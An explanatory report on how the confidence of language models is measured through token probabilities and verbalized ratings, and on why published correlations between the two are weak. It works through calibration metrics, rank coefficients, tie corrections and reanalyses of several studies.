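# Correlation between the confidence scores of a language model, and what a weak correlation implies

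## How confidence is read from a language model

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. Developers use these scores to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a person for checking. Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model gives to the pieces of text in its answer. Verbalized confidence is the number, category or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is. A way of obtaining a score is called a confidence channel, and these two channels can give quite different scores for the same answer.

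Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions. Asked where you would be concerned about finding a cavity, GPT-4 chose "teeth" with a probability of 0.69. The researchers then showed it the question, the options and the answer, and asked it to rate its certainty. It replied "very certain", the top of a six-step scale, which they counted as 1.00. Asked where you met your best friend since kindergarten, GPT-4 chose "School" with a probability of 0.99 but rated that answer "not certain", which counts as 0.20. Both numbers make some sense, because "School" is plainly the option the test-setter wants, but nobody could know where *you* met your friend.

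### From tokens to probabilities

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each step the network computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $L(T_i)$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(T_i)=\frac{e^{L(T_i)}}{\sum_j e^{L(T_j)}}$$

The software then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer $s$ of $N$ tokens to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

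$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Strictly, these are probabilities of what text comes next. How closely they relate to the truth of a claim depends a lot on the form of the question.

### Scores from token probabilities

Multiple choice is the easy case, because the answer is a single letter with a few known rivals. The score is the probability of the chosen option divided by the total for all the options:

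$$c_{\text{option}}=\frac{P(\text{chosen option})}{\sum_k P(\text{option }k)}$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "B", 0.06 to "A", 0.09 to "C" and the remaining 0.25 to tokens that are not options. The score for B is its share of the options' total probability, 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. When an option has variants such as "B" and "b", Kumar and colleagues take the more probable of the two before they divide. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, apply the softmax to the logits of the option tokens alone, which is equivalent to this division.

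This kind of score compares B only with the other listed options, so it doesn't show whether any of them is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, replaced the last option with "none of the above" and found that both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities dropped markedly.

A free-text answer has no fixed rivals, and its raw probability shrinks with every token: ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35. The usual remedy is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives 0.9 in this example:

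$$c_{\text{length}}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)\Big)^{1/N}$$

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that length normalization amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes about right and sometimes not. Length normalization also does not correct for paraphrase. "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" make the same claim but split the probability between them, so each can score low even when the claim itself is not in doubt.

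This score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, computed it for a fixed set of answers from five models with public weights, placing each answer after several different prompts. The average was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it.

Kadavath and colleagues got round paraphrase by asking the model about its answer. They showed it the question $x$ with a proposed answer $\hat y$, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability of the reply that stood for "True":

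$$P(\text{True})=p(\text{"True"}\mid x,\hat y)$$

P(True) reads the verdict on an answer from one short label, however the answer is worded. It falls between the two channels because it is a token probability, but the token is part of a judgement about the answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, its values clustered around 0.5 and matched accuracy poorly. Adding examples improved the match, and on short-answer tasks the model separated right from wrong answers better when the prompt also listed five answers it had sampled for the same question.

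### Scores from repeated sampling

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, drew ten answers per question, used a language model to identify which were equivalent, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence in that answer. If seven of the ten answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. This estimates the total probability the model assigns to all phrasings of the answer, but ten samples allow only steps of 0.1.

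Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of the samples. Kuhn and colleagues sample a set of answers, group those with the same meaning, add up the probabilities within each group $c$, and compute

$$SE(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x)$$

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over groups of answers that share a meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which the researchers checked with a small separate model. In their example, the answers to "What is the capital of France?" are "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) and "London" (0.1), and the entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the first two answers form one group with probability 0.9. Semantic entropy then falls to 0.33, while ordinary entropy over the three strings stays at 0.94. High entropy means low confidence, so anyone comparing entropy with a confidence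 score has to reverse its sign.

Grouping sampled answers by meaning takes judgement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a case in which some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups and so reported uncertainty over a difference that hardly mattered. Conversely, a model that repeats the same mistake every time has low semantic entropy even though its answer is wrong. Semantic entropy can also mislead when a question has many right answers. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) includes the request to name any prime number below 208. A model that gave a different prime each time would have high semantic entropy even though every answer was correct.

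### Verbalized confidence

Researchers can also ask the model to express its confidence in words or numbers. Tian and colleagues ask for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct. Zhang and colleagues ask for a score from 0 to 10 and divide it by ten. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses one prompt that asks for a score from 0 to 100 and another that tells the model to hedge its answer if it is uncertain. Hedges are closest to ordinary speech but hardest to score, because someone must first turn the wording into a number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares three expressions of doubt: words like "might", an outright "I don't know", and a score from 1 to 5.

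Categories must also be converted to numbers, and the choice of conversion affects the results. Kumar and colleagues spaced their six phrases evenly, from 1.0 for "very certain" to 0 for "very uncertain". Tian and colleagues tried two conversions for a scale that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". One used the probabilities that 123 survey respondents assigned to the phrases. The other gave each phrase the accuracy the model had achieved when using it on a separate set of questions, which builds a good match with accuracy into the score.

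When a model states its confidence as a number, such as "90", it generates that number token by token, just as it generates the answer. The number therefore has its own probability, which is not normally part of verbalized confidence.

### What each score requires

Lin and colleagues argue that verbalized confidence is practical because it works with any model that writes text. Token probabilities are available only if the provider exposes them. Farquhar and colleagues could not get them from GPT-4 at the time of their experiments, though they became available later. They instead used a discrete form of semantic entropy, which takes the share of samples in each group as that group's probability, and it performed about as well as the original. Zhang and colleagues note that many deployed systems still do not give users access to such internal signals.

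| Score | Scale | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 0 to 1 | Token probabilities and a fixed list of options |
| Length-normalized probability | 0 to 1 | Probabilities for every token of the answer |
| P(True) | 0 to 1 | A second query with token probabilities, or many repeats of it without them |
| Agreement among samples | 0 to 1 | Several answers as text, and a test of equivalence |
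| Semantic entropy | 0 upwards, high when uncertain | Several answers and a test of equivalence; token probabilities optional |
| Verbalized confidence | Set by the prompt | Text only, often a single reply |

### Agreement, calibration and internal uncertainty

It is easy to run together three questions about these scores. One is whether two scores agree with each other, and nobody needs to know the right answers to settle it. Zhang and colleagues divide agreement into association, the degree to which two scores rise and fall together across questions, and magnitude agreement, how close they are in value on a common scale. Verbalized scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 beside token scores of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 have perfect association and are 0.40 apart throughout. (Correlation coefficients, the usual measure of association, come in the next section.)

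Whether a score matches accuracy is a separate matter. It requires the right answers but no second score.

Another question is whether a score reflects the model's internal uncertainty, meaning whatever in the model represents how likely its answer is to be wrong. Researchers dispute the exact meaning of the term. A good match between scores and accuracy would not be enough to show that the scores reflect internal uncertainty. Lin and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence by labelling each arithmetic problem with the model's accuracy on that *type* of problem. They concede that this could give 10 × 10 = 100 a low confidence label just because most two-digit multiplications are hard for the model. A model's stated confidence could therefore match its accuracy fairly well if the model recognized hard types of problem, even if it didn't represent how likely a particular answer was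 to be wrong.

The term "internal confidence" adds to the confusion. Kumar and colleagues use it for token confidence, as do Zhang and colleagues, who say explicitly that they do not treat token confidence as the true uncertainty. Token probabilities do come from inside the model, but one still has to show that they represent its uncertainty about a claim.

### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

A score $c$ is calibrated if, among all answers that receive confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct:

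$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid c=p)=p$$

Of the answers with a score of 0.8, then, 80% should be right. With a limited number of answers one cannot check every value of $p$, so expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), the standard reference, uses bins of equal width. Within each bin $b$ one takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, and then averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the $n$ answers:

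$$ECE=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|$$

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. It depends only on the order of the scores, and ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

In an invented example, three confidence scores rate the same ten answers, five right and five wrong. Score A gives 0.9 to three of the right answers and two of the wrong ones, and 0.6 to the rest. Accuracy is 0.6 in the upper bin and 0.4 in the lower, so the gaps between score and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.2, which average to an ECE of 0.25. AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 25 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer scores higher in 4. Counting each tie as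 half gives an AUROC of (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60. Score B gives 0.5 to every answer. Score C gives 0.2 to every right answer and 0.1 to every wrong one.

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.45 | 1.00 |

B is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers but doesn't help separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones. C separates them without error, but its values are badly wrong as probabilities. A study that reports only one of the two measures can therefore make a score look much better or worse than it is.

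ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, and Tian and colleagues describe ECE as an average of squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. Kim and Kang observe that ECE also treats every score as a probability of being correct, which a geometric mean of token probabilities need not be.

### Origins

The modern comparison of these channels began with three papers from 2022 and 2023, on models since superseded. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems. Its stated confidence had a smaller squared error than the probability of its answer on questions with several right answers (22.0 against 37.4, in percentage terms), but a larger one on multiplication and division (15.5 against 10.4). Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that models of up to 52 billion parameters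 had well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, and introduced P(True). Tian and colleagues tested chat models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer. On trivia questions, GPT-4's verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for its "conditional probability", the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. For Claude 1 on science questions, verbalized confidence did worse, at 0.265 against 0.216. These comparisons did not use token probabilities, which most of the models did not expose, although people often cite the paper as showing that stated confidence beats them.

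## How agreement between two scores is calculated

Studies of confidence mostly measure association with one of three correlation coefficients, named after Pearson, Spearman and Kendall. Each runs from −1 to 1, but they can give quite different values for the same data. Take five invented answers:

| Answer | Token confidence | Verbalized confidence | Token rank | Verbalized rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
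| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 | 5 |

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's coefficient compares each score with its own average. With token confidence as $x$ and verbalized confidence as $y$,

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

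$r$ reaches 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line, and for the five answers it is 0.70. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) lists its weaknesses: outliers can distort it, and re-expressing a score on another scale changes it. Replacing the token probabilities above with their logarithms lowers $r$ to 0.63, although the order of the answers stays the same. This matters because some researchers use probabilities and others use log-probabilities.

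Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient calculated on the ranks. It measures how consistently one score rises with the other, whether in a straight line or a curve, so taking logarithms of the scores doesn't change it. For the five answers, it is 0.80.

Kendall's coefficient looks at pairs of answers. A pair is concordant if the answer with the higher token confidence also has the higher verbalized confidence, and discordant if the order is reversed. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ answers,

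$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five answers make ten pairs. Eight are concordant and two are discordant, so $\tau$ is $(8 - 2)/10 = 0.60$. Kendall's $\tau$ tends to be smaller than Spearman's coefficient on the same data, so if one paper reports a Kendall's value of 0.20 and another reports a Spearman's value of 0.24, the second model did not necessarily do better.

### Closeness in value

A constant gap between the two scores does not affect any of these coefficients. If a model's verbalized confidence is always exactly 0.3 above its token confidence, all three equal 1. In *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, Vallejos (2026) describes correlation as measuring departure from any straight line, and agreement as measuring departure from the line on which the two scores are equal.

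The simplest measure of magnitude agreement is the mean absolute difference:

$$MAD=\frac1n\sum_i |x_i-y_i|$$

In the example it is 0.3. A measure that combines association with closeness is the concordance correlation coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin introduced in 1989:

$$\rho_c=\frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $s_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two scores, and $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances. Vallejos shows that the concordance coefficient equals Pearson's coefficient multiplied by a correction factor, which is 1 only if the two scores have the same average and the same spread. If token confidence has a standard deviation of 0.15, the constant gap of 0.3 lowers the concordance coefficient to 0.33. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the same gap lowers it to 0.05. A low concordance coefficient can therefore reflect either a large gap between the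 scores or a small spread within them, so it helps to report the mean absolute difference as well.

Real models can also rank in opposite orders on association and magnitude agreement. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) measured both on reading-comprehension questions before trying to train the two scores closer together. Llama-3.2-3B had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 but an average gap of 38.7 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B had a lower correlation, 0.30, but a gap of only 9.4 points. Both of Gemma's scores were heavily concentrated between 90% and 100%, so they would be close to each other whether or not they responded to the same things.

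An average gap also doesn't show how much the gap varies between questions. The Bland–Altman method, a standard tool in medical research, sets limits 1.96 standard deviations above and below the mean difference. If the differences are roughly normal, about 95% of them fall between these limits. The standard deviations that Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues report would put the limits about 58 points apart for Gemma and 149 for Llama. These widths are rough because both scores are bounded and clustered, so their differences are unlikely to be normal. Still, even Gemma's two scores could be far apart on an individual question. The paper calls these differences "calibration error", which is confusing because they are calculated without using the correct answers.

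### Ties

Rank coefficients need care when answers tie, meaning that they have the same score. Verbalized confidence produces many ties, because a model choosing among six phrases must give the same phrase to many questions. If a share $p_k$ of the answers receives score $k$, two randomly chosen answers tie with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. With six equally common phrases, one pair in six would tie. If 80% of the answers received "very certain", at least 64% of pairs would tie.

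The usual treatment gives tied answers the average of the ranks they occupy and then calculates Pearson's coefficient on those ranks. Pohle and colleagues call the result the grade correlation, but standard software reports it as Spearman's. Several papers print a shorter formula instead, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of answer $i$:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

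The short formula is exact when there are no ties. In the table above, the squared differences add up to 4, which gives 0.80 again. The formula can be badly wrong when there are ties. Suppose a model adds "uncertain" to 19% of its answers at random. The true association with token confidence is zero, but in a large sample the short formula gives about 0.27, because it is derived for untied ranks, which vary more than tied ones.

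Kumar and colleagues print the short formula for their six-phrase scale. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) prints it for a scale of two words, "certain" and "uncertain". Standard software normally corrects for ties regardless of the formula a paper prints, so the misprint need not affect the published values. The next part shows how to check this for Ni and colleagues.

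Kendall's coefficient has a corrected version too, called tau-b. With $N=n(n-1)/2$ pairs in all, $T_x$ of them tied on token confidence and $T_y$ tied on verbalized confidence,

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_x)(N-T_y)}}$$

Goodman and Kruskal's gamma leaves out tied pairs and equals $(C-D)/(C+D)$, where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. It can reach 1 even when many pairs are tied, but if a model rarely outputs "uncertain", gamma is calculated from a small fraction of the pairs.

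### The ceiling on a two-word scale

Correcting for ties does not restore the full range from −1 to 1. Suppose a model labels a share $p$ of its answers "uncertain" and the rest "certain", while token confidence has no ties. Even in the best case, where every "uncertain" answer has lower token confidence than every "certain" one, the correlation stays below 1 because token confidence varies among answers with the same label.

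For Spearman's coefficient, rescale the token ranks to run from 0 to 1. In the best case the "uncertain" answers occupy the ranks from 0 to $p$ and average $p/2$. The "certain" answers occupy the rest and average $(1+p)/2$. The two averages are always 0.5 apart. The covariance between the word (coded 0 or 1) and the rank is $p(1-p)$ times that distance, or $p(1-p)/2$. The standard deviation of the word is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and that of the ranks is $\sqrt{1/12}$. Dividing the covariance by both gives

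$$\rho_{\max}=\frac{p(1-p)/2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{1/12}}=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

For tau-b, count pairs. A share $2p(1-p)$ of them consists of one "certain" and one "uncertain" answer, and in the best case all of these are concordant. No pair ties on token confidence, so the denominator of tau-b, as a share of all pairs, is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$. Hence

$$\tau_{b,\max}=\frac{2p(1-p)}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$$

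If the model uses each word half the time, the highest possible correlations are 0.87 for Spearman and 0.71 for tau-b. If it says "uncertain" after only 5% of its answers, they fall to 0.38 and 0.31. Other published bounds may apply to coefficients without the tie correction. For example, *Fast computation of latent correlations* (2020) derives a limit of $2p(1-p)$ for uncorrected Kendall, which is 0.50 when the words are equally common.

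Longer scales also have ceilings. The variance formulas given by Pohle and colleagues imply that the highest possible Spearman correlation between an untied score and one whose values have shares $p_k$ is $\sqrt{1-\sum_k p_k^3}$. If six phrases are used equally often, the ceiling is 0.99. If one phrase takes 80% of the answers and the other five divide the rest equally, the ceiling is 0.70, hardly higher than with two words. The ceiling falls mainly because scores crowd into a few values (saturation), rather than because the list of phrases is short.

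When the two groups overlap, the same calculation connects the coefficients to AUROC. Let $A$ be the probability that a randomly chosen "certain" answer has higher token confidence than a randomly chosen "uncertain" one. Then

$$\rho=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}\,(2A-1),\qquad \tau_b=\sqrt{2p(1-p)}\,(2A-1)$$

This AUROC measures how well token confidence separates the two words, with no reference to whether the answers are right.

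### A worked case: Ni and colleagues

Ni and colleagues asked four models, all since superseded, to answer factual questions in a few words and then add "certain" or "uncertain". Their token score was the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. This is length-normalized probability on a different scale, where a higher score means lower confidence. All four models answered Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo ("ChatGPT") and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct ("GPT-Instruct"), also answered 1,513 questions asking for a celebrity's mother or father ("Parent") and 1,513 asking for a child of that parent ("Child"). The researchers left Llama-2 and Mistral out of these two sets because they often refused questions containing names.

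Llama-2 output "uncertain" after 18.9% of its answers to Natural Questions, and the Spearman correlation was 0.24. With $p=0.189$, the ceiling is about 0.68, so $2A-1$ is 0.24/0.68, or 0.35, and the AUROC is also about 0.68 (the match with the ceiling is a coincidence). This means that a randomly chosen "certain" answer has higher token confidence than a randomly chosen "uncertain" one about 68% of the time, which is well above chance but far from a clean separation. The last two columns below repeat this calculation for every model and question set. Those values are this report's own calculations, not results from Ni and colleagues, and they assume that token confidence has few ties.

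| Model and questions | Share "uncertain" | Reported Spearman | Ceiling | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Natural Questions | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-Instruct, Natural Questions | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Instruct, Parent | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| GPT-Instruct, Child | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
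| ChatGPT, Parent | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT, Child | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

On Natural Questions, Mistral's correlation is 50% larger than Llama-2's, but their AUROC values are only 0.03 apart. Most of the difference in correlation comes from Mistral's more even use of the two words. GPT-Instruct's correlation on Parent is low because token confidence barely separates the two words. Uneven use of the words explains little of this, since the ceiling on the correlation there is 0.83.

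The calculation works only if the published coefficients include the tie correction, and two checks suggest they do. On a two-word scale, the corrected Spearman coefficient should be $\sqrt{3/2}$, or about 1.22, times Kendall's tau-b, whereas the uncorrected ratio would be 1.5. All eight published pairs fit 1.22 within rounding; Llama-2's are 0.24 and 0.20. Ni and colleagues also correlated the two words with whether the answer was correct. Because both scores are binary, the corrected Spearman and Kendall values should be identical, and they are, at 0.22 each for Llama-2. Calculating the correlation from the published shares of right and wrong answers under each word also gives 0.22.

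Two scores' correlations with correctness can also be hard to compare, because their maximum possible values may differ. Llama-2's token confidence had a Spearman correlation of 0.31 with correctness, against 0.22 for the confidence it stated in words. Llama-2 said "certain" after 81% of its answers, but only 30% of all its answers were correct, so most of its "certain" answers had to be wrong. With those shares, the correlation for stated confidence could not exceed 0.31, while the maximum for token confidence was 0.79. The AUROC was about 0.70 for token confidence and 0.59 for stated confidence. Token confidence is still the better guide to which answers are right, but the two correlations alone don't show how much better.

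Ni and colleagues also turned token confidence into a two-way label, choosing the cut-off on a fifth of the questions. For Llama-2, this label matched correctness on 72.5% of the remaining answers, while the confidence the model stated in words matched on 45.1%. Marking every answer "uncertain" would have done almost as well as the token-based label, because 70.4% of Llama-2's answers were wrong.

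### Single answers and averages over bins

The same study reports a second, much higher set of correlations. The researchers sorted the answers by token confidence, divided them into ten equal bins, averaged both scores within each bin and correlated the ten pairs of averages. For Llama-2 on Natural Questions, binning raised the Spearman correlation from 0.24 to 0.75 and Kendall's from 0.20 to 0.73.

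Averaging removes the scatter of single answers and keeps the trend. For example, the share of "certain" answers might rise in equal steps across ten bins, from 66% in the lowest to 96% in the highest, with no further pattern inside the bins. The ten averages would be in perfect order, so their Spearman correlation would be 1, but the correlation over single answers would be only 0.24. Someone predicting the word for a particular answer would guess "certain" in every bin, since it is the more common word even in the lowest one. That guess would be wrong 19% of the time, the same as without using token confidence.

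Binning also removes the two-word ceiling, because a bin average can take many values. The binned coefficient depends on the order of the averages, not on the size of the differences between them. In the imagined case, averages that rose only from 80% to 82% would also give a correlation of 1, as long as they stayed in the same order.

Correlations over binned averages can rank cases differently from correlations over single answers. For ChatGPT, the Spearman correlation over single answers was higher on Child than on Parent (0.28 against 0.20), but over ten bins it was much lower (0.48 against 0.88). With only ten points, a few averages out of order can change the coefficient a lot. If the two scores were unrelated, Spearman's coefficient over ten points would have a standard error of about one third.

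A binned correlation can reasonably show whether "uncertain" becomes more common as token confidence falls, but a developer who wants to send doubtful answers to a person for checking needs the instance-level correlation. Averaging over whole models or tasks can also hide weak agreement on individual answers. Zhang and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.483 across settings but a mean of 0.135 within them.

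### Intervals and reporting

The bootstrap can estimate the margin of error for a correlation calculated from a limited set of questions. It draws questions at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, keeping each question's two scores together, and then recalculates the coefficient. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. If a study asks a model the same question under several prompts, each draw should include all the replies to that question, because treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. If "uncertain" is very rare, some of the new samples may not contain it, and the coefficient is undefined for those samples.

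Pohle and colleagues also derive formulas for confidence intervals that remain valid when some scores are tied, and recommend the Fisher transformation, $\tfrac12\log\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$, for coefficients close to −1 or 1. For a Spearman correlation near zero, their results imply a 95% margin of error of roughly $1.96/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of questions. This margin is about 0.05 for 1,513 questions and 0.14 for 200, so with 200 questions a true correlation of 0.10 would often be hard to distinguish from zero.

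Zhang and colleagues capped their larger question sets at 200 questions. To test how much this mattered, they drew 500 random subsets of 200 from bigger pools, and about 94% to 95% of the estimates fell within 0.10 of the value for the whole pool. These figures combine correlations with accuracy, ECE and distance, so they do not give the margin for correlations alone. They suggest that the broad pattern holds in samples of this size, but small differences between two models could easily be due to the choice of questions.

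A significance test is a poor substitute for a confidence interval, because with enough questions even a trivial correlation is significant. Reported significance levels can also be wrong. Kumar and colleagues mark every coefficient in their main table as significant at the 1% level, including one printed as 0.00. A value that rounds to 0.00 could reach that level only with more than 250,000 questions.

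A report of agreement between two confidence scores should name the coefficient, explain how it treats ties, and say whether it covers single answers or averages. It should give the number of questions, an interval for the coefficient, and, where the scores share a scale, a measure of how closely their values match. It should also say how many replies contained no usable score; Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues reported under 5%. The most useful addition is the share of answers at each level of verbalized confidence, which takes only one line. Ni and colleagues published those shares, which are needed to calculate that Llama-2's coefficient of 0.24 could have been at most 0.68.

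## What correlations have been found

Published correlations between token confidence and verbalized confidence range from slightly below zero to 0.99. Most of those calculated over single answers are below 0.5. The highest come from a study that used a different kind of token probability and seems to have correlated averages.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Kumar and colleagues tested six models, all since superseded, on five sets of multiple-choice questions: common sense (CommonsenseQA), riddles (RiddleSense) and science (QASC, OpenBookQA and ARC). A second prompt asked for the rating on the six-phrase scale and attributed the answer to "a language model". The researchers hoped that this third-person wording would stop the model from favouring its own answer. These are the Spearman correlations with token confidence, with the average for each model added:

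| Model | CommonsenseQA | QASC | RiddleSense | OpenBookQA | ARC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| InstructGPT-3 + RLHF | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| InstructGPT-3 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.14 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
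| Phi-2 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-4's average as 0.42, a difference that rounding can explain. The correlation rises with each version of GPT-3, and the researchers suggest that scale and human feedback may explain GPT-4's lead. But successive commercial models differ in many ways, so the table can't show which change raised the correlation.

The paper claims that every value is significant at the 1% level. This is not credible for Phi-2's 0.00 and nearly as implausible for GPT-3's three values of 0.01 or −0.01. Each of GPT-3's values would need about 29,000 questions to reach that level, far more than sets of this kind usually contain. It is safer to treat these entries as showing no measurable association. Phi-2 and Zephyr also often failed to give a usable rating. Phi-2 once listed four of the phrases in a row, and Zephyr sometimes just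 repeated the answer options.

The wording of the certainty prompt made less difference than the choice of model. Kumar and colleagues gave InstructGPT-3 + RLHF five versions of the prompt, from a plain numerical scale to the full prompt with phrases, answer options and third-person wording. The full prompt produced the two highest correlations, 0.40 on both CommonsenseQA and QASC, but lower correlations than the numerical scale on RiddleSense and OpenBookQA. Both prompts averaged 0.31 over the five datasets, and the averages for all five versions were between 0.28 and 0.32.

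GPT-4 mostly answered "very certain" or "fairly certain", and some later models give scores in an even narrower range. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo whether 250 arguments were logically valid, then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Both models gave 100 every time. The correlation is undefined when the scores don't vary, so an average across studies should exclude such cases rather than count them as zero.

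On 187 questions about causation, the same two models varied their scores a little more. Pawitan and Holmes compared the median token probability of answers scored 95 or above with that of answers scored lower. The printed medians are lower for the higher-scored answers, at 0.9770 against 0.9999 for GPT-4o and 0.9966 against 0.9998 for GPT-4 Turbo. Either this is the actual result or the numbers are in the wrong order, and the surrounding text doesn't settle which. Token probability was more clearly related to whether the models kept their answers when Pawitan and Holmes asked them to think again, which they did more often if the original token probability had been high.

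### Thirty models on eight classification tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested many more models in an August 2026 paper. They used 16 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 14 instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow requests. All come from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and most have 3 to 14 billion parameters. The eight classification tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, spotting paraphrases and answering general-knowledge questions. Unlike Kumar and colleagues, they had the model write its answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10 in a single reply.

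The instance-level Pearson correlation between a model's confidence scores averaged 0.135 across all settings, where a setting is one model on one task with one prompt. Base models ran every task under two prompts, so they account for 256 of the 363 settings in the paper's regression and have more weight in this average.

The correlation also varies a lot between tasks and prompts. For one base model, Qwen2.5-14B, the paper lists the correlation for every task and prompt. The 16 values average 0.35 and range from −0.09 on a cause-and-effect task to 0.82 on Conceptual Combinations, a task about the meanings of words and phrases. With the other prompt, the correlation on that task was 0.44.

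### Why averages correlate more strongly

Zhang and colleagues also averaged each score within every setting and correlated the averages. The correlation was 0.48 over all settings, but 0.26 among base models alone and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models. The overall correlation can be higher than the correlation within either group because instruction-tuned models tend to have higher averages on both scores. Their mean token confidence, for example, was about 0.88, compared with 0.57 and 0.60 for base models under their two prompts.

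The covariance of two scores splits into a part from within the groups and a part from the differences between them. With $w_g$ as the share of the data in group $g$,

$$\text{cov}(x,y)=\sum_g w_g\,\text{cov}_g(x,y)+\sum_g w_g(\bar x_g-\bar x)(\bar y_g-\bar y)$$

Suppose there are two equally large groups, and one averages 0.3 higher than the other on both scores. Within each group, the scores are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.15, so the covariance within groups is zero. Each group's average lies 0.15 from the overall average on both scores, so the covariance between groups is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Each score's total variance is 0.0225 within groups plus 0.0225 between them, or 0.045. The pooled correlation is therefore 0.0225/0.045 = 0.5, although the scores are unrelated within each group.

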